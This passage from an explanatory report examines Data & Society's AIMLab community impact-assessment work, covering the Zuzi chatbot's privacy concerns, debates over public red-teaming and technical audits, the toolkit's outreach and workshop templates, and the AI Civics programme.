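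Shared phones also remain a danger. Zuzi is available on WhatsApp and Facebook, according to Paris Peace Forum's *Zuzi AI* (2025), and such services normally keep past messages, which a partner could read. GRIT promises in its app-store listing that conversations with Zuzi are "completely confidential", while according to the privacy label, the app may collect users' location, contacts and content without linking them to anyone's identity. The label covers the whole app, including a panic button that needs the user's location, so it does not show what Zuzi itself collects. A frightened user might still find the two statements as confusing as pilot participants found Zuzi's original privacy messages.

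### Arguments for and against public red-teaming

Community red-teaming predates these pilots. It adapts a military and cybersecurity practice in which a small team of experts tries to defeat its own organisation's plans or defences. *Scaling Up Mischief*, by AIMLab members Metcalf and Singh, discusses its use on AI and was published in the Harvard Data Science Review in December 2023. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 26 interviews and observations at three public events. The best known of these events was a 2023 contest at DEF CON, a large security conference, where thousands of people tested chatbots from major companies.

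The main argument for inviting the public is that they resemble a chatbot's eventual users more closely than computer scientists do. They also know things that developers don't. At DEF CON, a community college student asked about her small home town in India, and the model's reply contained nothing specific to the town. Organisers also value the events as education, because people who have made a chatbot fail may trust it less.

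However, the AI company Anthropic found that community exercises tend to reveal general types of harm rather than clear threats in high-risk areas. Instructions also affect what participants find. The DEF CON organisers gave participants 21 categories of harm so that they would not overlook known problems, but one practitioner told Singh and colleagues that people given such a list tend to rely on it and stop looking for anything new. AIMLab's scenario-writing partly avoids this problem because participants start from a person's situation and decide for themselves what counts as harm.

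Many of the practitioners' complaints were about what happens after testing. Companies rarely told hired testers what they had changed, and some interviewees feared that the practice would become "security theater". A participant at DEF CON suspected that the companies valued people's data more than their feedback. Even a willing developer may be unable to fix a problem. One engineer explained that the people who know how to change a model work far from the organisations that decide how to use it. Kwanele, for example, could rewrite Zuzi's referrals but did not own GPT-4.

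Singh and his co-authors also object that the public usually gets to judge only systems that companies have already built. Zuzi's first workshop was a partial exception. Participants described the answers they wanted before they tried the chatbot, but Kwanele had already chosen to build one.

An interviewee compared red-teaming to a rapid Covid test, where a positive result probably means there is a problem but a negative one doesn't rule one out. If the students didn't find a particular fault in Zenith, that would therefore be only weak evidence that it is safe. In Siegel Family Endowment's *Ranjit Singh reflects on the possibilities and limits of red-teaming*, Singh warns that relying on red-teaming alone could create a false sense of safety, partly because it examines a system only at particular moments. He recommends combining it with external audits, impact assessments and ways for people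 to seek redress.

### Would a technical audit have missed these risks?

In its summary of the three pilots, Data & Society makes the stronger claim that participants found risks that "technical audits alone would miss", including the retraumatisation of survivors and dependency on wellness chatbots. The report on Zenith says only that audits "often miss" such risks. Neither the summary nor the chatbot reports describe a technical audit of the same systems, so AIMLab offers no direct comparison to support either claim.

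Auditors could have found several of the problems without a workshop. Zuzi gave inconsistent answers when users rephrased a question, and an engineer can test for this by entering the same question in many forms. Auditors can also check whether a referral is out of date or how a chatbot replies to a message about self-harm. The scenario in which a partner reads T's phone better supports AIMLab's approach, because Zuzi's answer would get full marks on a test that scored only accuracy. But an auditor who consulted a specialist in domestic violence might well have thought of the partner.

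A later study, *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), examines some of the same issues through a more formal evaluation. Experts evaluated chatbots' answers to real questions from survivors whose abusers had used technology against them. They judged the answers on accuracy, completeness, safety and actionability (whether a survivor could act on the advice). The researchers also surveyed 114 survivors about actionability. Advice to confide in a trusted person, for example, could do badly on that measure if a survivor has nobody to confide in. But the study was designed to judge answers, and it did not test whether survivors notice risks that auditors overlook.

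To test AIMLab's claim, researchers could give the same version of a chatbot to technical auditors, specialists in domestic violence and survivors. Each group would have the same amount of time and work without seeing the others' findings. The researchers could then identify the risks that only survivors had raised and track the chatbot's use to learn which of those risks caused harm.

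## The toolkit: choosing whom to ask and running the sessions

After the pilots, AIMLab turned its methods into a toolkit of free templates that a city, nonprofit or company can use without the lab's help. Data & Society published the current edition of the toolkit in May 2026 with the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that San José founded. It contains an outreach plan, draft emails, slides, scripts, consent forms, a template for analysing the discussions, and short and long versions of a final report. AIMLab wrote it for organisations without a large technical team that can talk to the people a system may affect. They can start at any stage, from defining a problem to handling a public outcry, but AIMLab advises starting as early as possible.

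### What goes in and what comes out

A city begins with one named system and at least three groups of people to consult. For each partner organisation, it needs time for two 90-minute sessions, as well as an accessible room with a screen, trained interpreters, snacks, childcare, gift cards for participants and a payment to the organisation. Someone must also answer the public's questions afterwards. If a department lacks the time or money for a step, AIMLab wants the department's staff to ask why, and whether they could deal with the matter elsewhere, before cutting the step.

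The GovAI Coalition's *Community Engagement Handbook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reuses several of AIMLab's templates, suggests how much to pay. Its draft invitation offers each participant $100 per session and the organisation $300 in total, for a group of up to eight people including the organisation's own staff. At those rates, two full sessions with each of three organisations would cost up to $5,700, excluding interpreters, childcare, food and city employees' time.

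The city ends up with a report, which AIMLab recommends publishing and sharing with participants. The report will contain few numbers, because the process "does not quantify the changes introduced by a system". It cannot show how often a system makes mistakes, whether it makes more of them for one group than another, or whether it works better than the service it replaces. The city also can't infer from eight participants how many other residents share their worries. Data & Society's *Session 2 Run of Show*, the timetable for the second meeting, describes participants' concerns as priorities for later measurement. A city can therefore use the sessions to learn which harms to look for, but someone still has to find out how common they are. That may be difficult for the organisations the toolkit is meant to help, since they have few technical staff.

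### Who counts as affected

Data & Society's *Outreach Plan* is a worksheet for choosing whom to consult. In an invented example, a city wants a chatbot to take reports of potholes, missed rubbish collections and broken street lights, a job its 311 call centre does now.

Staff start by naming the system, so that residents can advise on whether and how to use that particular chatbot rather than on AI in general. AIMLab adds that any system affecting access to housing, employment or healthcare calls for robust public engagement, though the coalition's version of the worksheet omits this advice. A chatbot for reporting potholes could qualify, because tenants might also use it to report a flat without heating.

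Next, staff list groups that have had little part in the city's past decisions about technology. They name disabled residents and the call-centre workers. They then identify the technique behind the system, in this case a large language model, and search for evidence that it works less well for some people. They find that such models are often weaker in languages with little text online. They then work out who would suffer if the system had the known faults: residents with limited English, and call-centre workers who would have to correct misdirected reports.

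Staff also consider vulnerable groups specific to the area. AIMLab's examples include a large immigrant community with little voice in technology policy and the students of a Deaf university. The imaginary city has many Hmong speakers, whose families came from Southeast Asia. Staff must choose at least three groups from all these answers, and they choose Hmong speakers, disabled residents and call-centre workers.

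The last step is to find organisations that represent them. An ideal partner has direct ties to its community, full-time staff and an interest in advocacy or policy, though AIMLab says volunteer groups can be valuable too. The city picks a Hmong family association, a disability-rights centre and the call-centre workers' union. Staff also check whether any colleague already knows these groups. A librarian who runs a Hmong story hour can introduce them to the association's director, and an introduction is more likely to get a reply than an email to a general address.

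### The curb-cut argument

AIMLab starts with people at high risk because it expects everyone else to benefit too. Data & Society's *Start Here*, the toolkit's original introduction, compares this to curb cuts, the small ramps where a pavement meets the road. Wheelchair users are the first to notice a missing ramp, but ramps also help parents with pushchairs, cyclists and delivery workers. Similarly, if Hmong speakers persuade the city to let people switch from the chatbot to a human, English speakers with complicated problems can switch too.

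The outreach plan supports the argument with the real case of a health insurance algorithm that used the cost of patients' care to estimate their medical needs. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same costs, so the algorithm underestimated what they needed. AIMLab argues that patients' groups would probably have asked the right questions if the insurer had explained the algorithm to them before using it. This is plausible, because people who have struggled to get treatment know that low spending does not mean good health. But nobody held such a meeting, and researchers exposed the bias by analysing data.

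The curb-cut comparison also makes the interests of different groups look more compatible than they sometimes are. Curb cuts can cause trouble for blind people, who may use the edge of the pavement to tell where the road begins, so cities add textured paving. In San José, people living in vehicles wanted to avoid penalties, while other residents wanted the vehicles gone, so protecting the first group did not satisfy the second.

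Young (2025), in *Participatory AI?*, defends the choice on narrower grounds. She accepts that the people closest to a risk do not represent everyone, but argues they suggest specific changes that developers can act on. She contrasts them with citizens' assemblies, whose organisers select a random sample that reflects the population. Assemblies can hear a wide range of views, but their advice is often abstract, and people with little at stake may outnumber those with the most to lose. A random sample could, however, include someone no official had thought to list.

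### Running the sessions

The first session is a 90-minute interactive lecture on what AI is and how it works. In the imaginary city, a speaker would explain that a language model produces likely text and can give a fluent answer that is wrong. Experts answer questions. AIMLab tries to provide enough background for a discussion without deciding in advance what people should worry about, though whoever gives the lecture still chooses which faults to mention. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), a review of the field, also recommends helping people understand AI before asking them to take part in designing it.

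The second session deals with the chatbot itself. AIMLab's sample timetable comes from an object-detection pilot like San José's, but a city can adapt it. The right-hand column shows what might happen at the Hmong association.

| Part | Minutes | In the imaginary session |
|---|---|---|
| Welcome | 7–8 | The facilitator explains why the city came and says nobody needs technical knowledge |
| Introductions | 8 | People give their names and their connection to the association |
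| The system | 5–7 | City staff explain what the chatbot would do and which problem it should solve |
| First reactions | 10 | Someone asks whether a person will read the reports |
| Hopes | 15 | A shopkeeper would like to report a problem at night without waiting for an interpreter |
| Concerns | 15 | A tenant fears that her landlord will find out who complained about the heating |
| Expectations | 15 | People want the city to delete their phone numbers once it has fixed the problem |
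| Closing | 5 | The facilitator repeats the main points and explains what happens next |

In a group of eight, the 15 minutes for concerns give each person less than two minutes, and even less if an interpreter has to repeat everything. AIMLab recommends longer or extra sessions for complex or disputed systems. The questions in the last long discussion cover how the city will use the data, who can see it, how long it will be kept and what protections the community will have. Participants can object to the whole project when they discuss their concerns, but the script has no question about whether the city should abandon it.

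At the union's session, a call-centre worker explains that people who report "a bad smell" are sometimes describing a gas leak. Staff know to ask more questions, but the chatbot might treat the report as a rubbish complaint. Here the method works as AIMLab intends, because the worker knows the job well enough to spot a danger that the city's technical staff might never have thought of.

Afterwards, city staff search the notes from all three groups for questions, concerns and personal experiences. They decide to keep the telephone line and send every report of a smell to a person. They also decide to test the chatbot on 200 old reports in both English and Hmong to measure its error rates, which the sessions could not do. The city refuses to delete phone numbers immediately because it has to keep records for two years, and it explains this in its public report.

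The original timetable also included a final session where participants would comment on the combined findings. The 2026 edition lists materials for only two sessions and recommends sharing the report once it is finished. Leaving out the final session saves money, but it gives the tenant no set occasion before publication to point out that staff have misunderstood her.

### People the outreach plan can miss

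The search for past evidence works only if someone has already studied the problem. Researchers may have tested a language model in Spanish but not in Hmong, and a new technique may not have been studied at all. The worksheet's questions about overlooked and local groups partly make up for this, but the answers depend on what city staff know about their residents.

The search also focuses on accuracy. Even if the chatbot worked perfectly, the city might close the call centre. Staff who considered only the consequences of known faults would miss those job losses, much as AIMLab missed Zenith's effect on the company's human psychics. The GovAI Coalition, in its advice on mapping stakeholders, asks which unions and other groups represent workers a new system might affect. AIMLab could usefully add that question to its worksheet.

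Working through organisations also misses some people and views. The Hmong association may know families who use its services but not younger people who avoid it, and its director may disagree with many members. Groups with full-time staff are easier for a city to work with, and people who belong to no group have nobody to invite them. In her 2024 essay for Data & Society, Kneese admitted that using a few people as proxies for a whole community can increase distrust. She also asked what researchers assume when they decide which communities to include. The toolkit gives that decision to city staff rather than residents, and requires staff to write down their reasons.

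Other researchers have the same difficulties. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 AI projects that involved the public or other stakeholders, and interviewed five researchers. Most of the projects found participants through organisations, and the researchers usually made the first approach. All five interviewees relied heavily on personal contacts. One, at a nonprofit, said that staying "too close to home" meant talking to the same people with the same interests, and so often contacted strangers, though this frequently failed. Another described a colleague who had emailed dozens of local nonprofits without starting any collaborations.

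These findings make it hard to follow all of AIMLab's advice at once. An introduction from a colleague makes a reply more likely, but it also leads the city back to groups it has asked before. Kneese worried about this, and about asking people to work for nothing. Payment and childcare help more with unpaid work than with repeated requests, because a small organisation may have no staff time to spare even if it is paid. Kim and colleagues recommend recording refusals and unanswered invitations, which few researchers do. If the city's report listed them, readers could see whose views were missing. The study included no interviews with community groups, so it lacks an important perspective.

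### Local work and standard templates

AIMLab's researchers have long recognised that participation depends on local knowledge, while technology companies want to sell the same product everywhere. *Participation versus scale* (Young, Ehsan and colleagues, 2024), which four Data & Society staff members co-wrote, describes three differences between commercial AI and participatory projects. Companies develop AI centrally, while participatory projects are spread across many places. Companies sort the public into categories they can calculate, such as users of a certain age, while communities define themselves. And companies tend to value public input because it improves a product, while the participatory tradition also values it for its own sake. Young and colleagues do not think these differences are permanent. Commercial AI spread because companies invested heavily in infrastructure, and the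 paper argues that participation needs similar investment.

Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (2024), are less hopeful about the large general-purpose models behind products like the city's chatbot. Young was also a lead author. The team examined several ways companies collect outside views, including ratings of a model's answers, public votes on its rules, and red-teaming. In nearly every case the company still decided what to do with the results. The researchers call this limit the "participatory ceiling" and attribute it partly to companies' reluctance to share control and partly to the models' lack of a specific purpose. A teacher can say a lot about a tutoring program in her own classroom, but much less about whether "being respectful" should matter more to a model than "conveying clear intentions".

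They propose dividing the work into three layers. The "foundation" is the general model, and the "surface" is a particular use of it, such as the chatbot. The "subfloor" between them consists of data, rules and tests that organisations in one field share. In one hypothetical case, patients' groups pool recordings of different accents and dialects to improve software that transcribes medical appointments. Each clinic then discusses with its own patients whether to use it. Cities could similarly collect service requests in Hmong and test every vendor's chatbot on them, so that no single city would have to ask its Hmong residents to start the work from scratch.

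AIMLab's templates also save work. Every city needs a consent form and a clear explanation of AI, and there is little reason for each to write its own. But residents of the imaginary city have limited influence. They can persuade officials to keep the telephone line or reject the chatbot, but they cannot make the company that built the model improve the model's Hmong. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (Moats and a co-author, 2024) goes further than the toolkit, arguing that communities should work on specific problems and have a stake in the result, including ownership of data or models.

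In September 2024, AIMLab's team wrote for Data & Society that almost all its pilots had taken far longer than expected. One product changed dramatically 20 minutes before the first workshop. Elsewhere, staff who were working with the team lost their jobs. A city that downloads the templates will spend less time preparing, but trust is harder to copy, and the city may face the same delays without experienced researchers to help.

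### Why AIMLab began to speak of engagement

The pilots depended on relationships that took months to build, so the team came to prefer the name "impact engagement". The team wrote that one or two workshops "should not be the end of the story", even if developers accepted every recommendation.

Residents in one city asked for workshops on how people use AI, because they wanted something for themselves and not only to evaluate a system for the city. The first session partly meets this request, and a city can run it without the second. The toolkit's title has gone back to "assessment", the word legislators use, but the consent form in the coalition's handbook still calls the final document an "Impact Engagement Report".

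This idea is in tension with a toolkit that plans for two sessions per organisation. Officials could complete both, publish a report and never contact the participants again. AIMLab encourages officials to keep a point of contact and repeat the second session as a project changes, but it cannot make them do so.

### How far the toolkit has spread

Data & Society's *Our Impact* says AIMLab helped bring AI resources and educational materials to more than 900 cities, states, tribal governments and other public bodies through its partnerships with San José and the coalition. This figure measures reach, not how many of those bodies opened the toolkit, held a session or changed a decision. The Open Government Partnership, an international organisation that promotes transparent government, has also pointed officials to the institute's toolkits and scripts, but that does not show that officials used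 them.

The coalition's handbook is the clearest sign of outside adoption because it reproduces AIMLab's outreach plan, timetable and consent form. It also describes work in three cities, though none is clearly a new user of the toolkit. San José was AIMLab's own pilot. Portland, Oregon, held its public discussion in May 2024, before AIMLab published the toolkit. Long Beach surveyed residents and then ran five workshops on generative AI, digital skills and privacy, with Data & Society among its advisers. Those workshops taught residents about AI but did not assess a particular system. Long Beach officials later told Government Technology that they were looking for funding and staff to expand the workshops.

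No outside body appears to have published an evaluation of the toolkit or a completed report based on it. AIMLab invites users to contact it through an online form, so it may know of unpublished assessments.

The handbook also changes the message in places. It says residents' input led San José to remove tents from its list of targets, but doesn't mention the Guardian article that Young and Kneese considered more influential. To persuade senior officials, it suggests arguing, among other things, that early engagement can "reduce public resistance to change" and "does not delay AI implementation". These arguments may win over a reluctant manager, but AIMLab says it wants to make room for refusal, and a manager who approved the sessions to reduce resistance may not welcome a request to cancel the project.

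### AI Civics

Data & Society's next programme, AI Civics, focuses less on officials and more on residents. It launched on 12 May 2026 with $2 million from Humanity AI, a group of philanthropic funders (Data & Society, 2026). Young leads the two-year programme. Its first partner is the Digital Public Library of America, which works with libraries across the country, and the institute plans to add labour organisations, faith groups and schools.

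Data & Society says AIMLab's work laid the foundation for AI Civics. A more immediate source was a series of public events with the New York Public Library in autumn 2025. According to the institute's essay *Building Civic Strength for an AI Era* (2026), people at the events were anxious about AI even when they used it, and wanted to know how they could influence what happened. The essay criticises "AI literacy" courses that teach people to use the technology but leave them to cope with its effects on their own. AI Civics is meant to teach them how public decisions work and where they can intervene. For example, workers can bargain over AI in their contracts, parents can press a school district to change what it buys, and residents can oppose a permit for a data centre, all without waiting for a city to invite them to a session.
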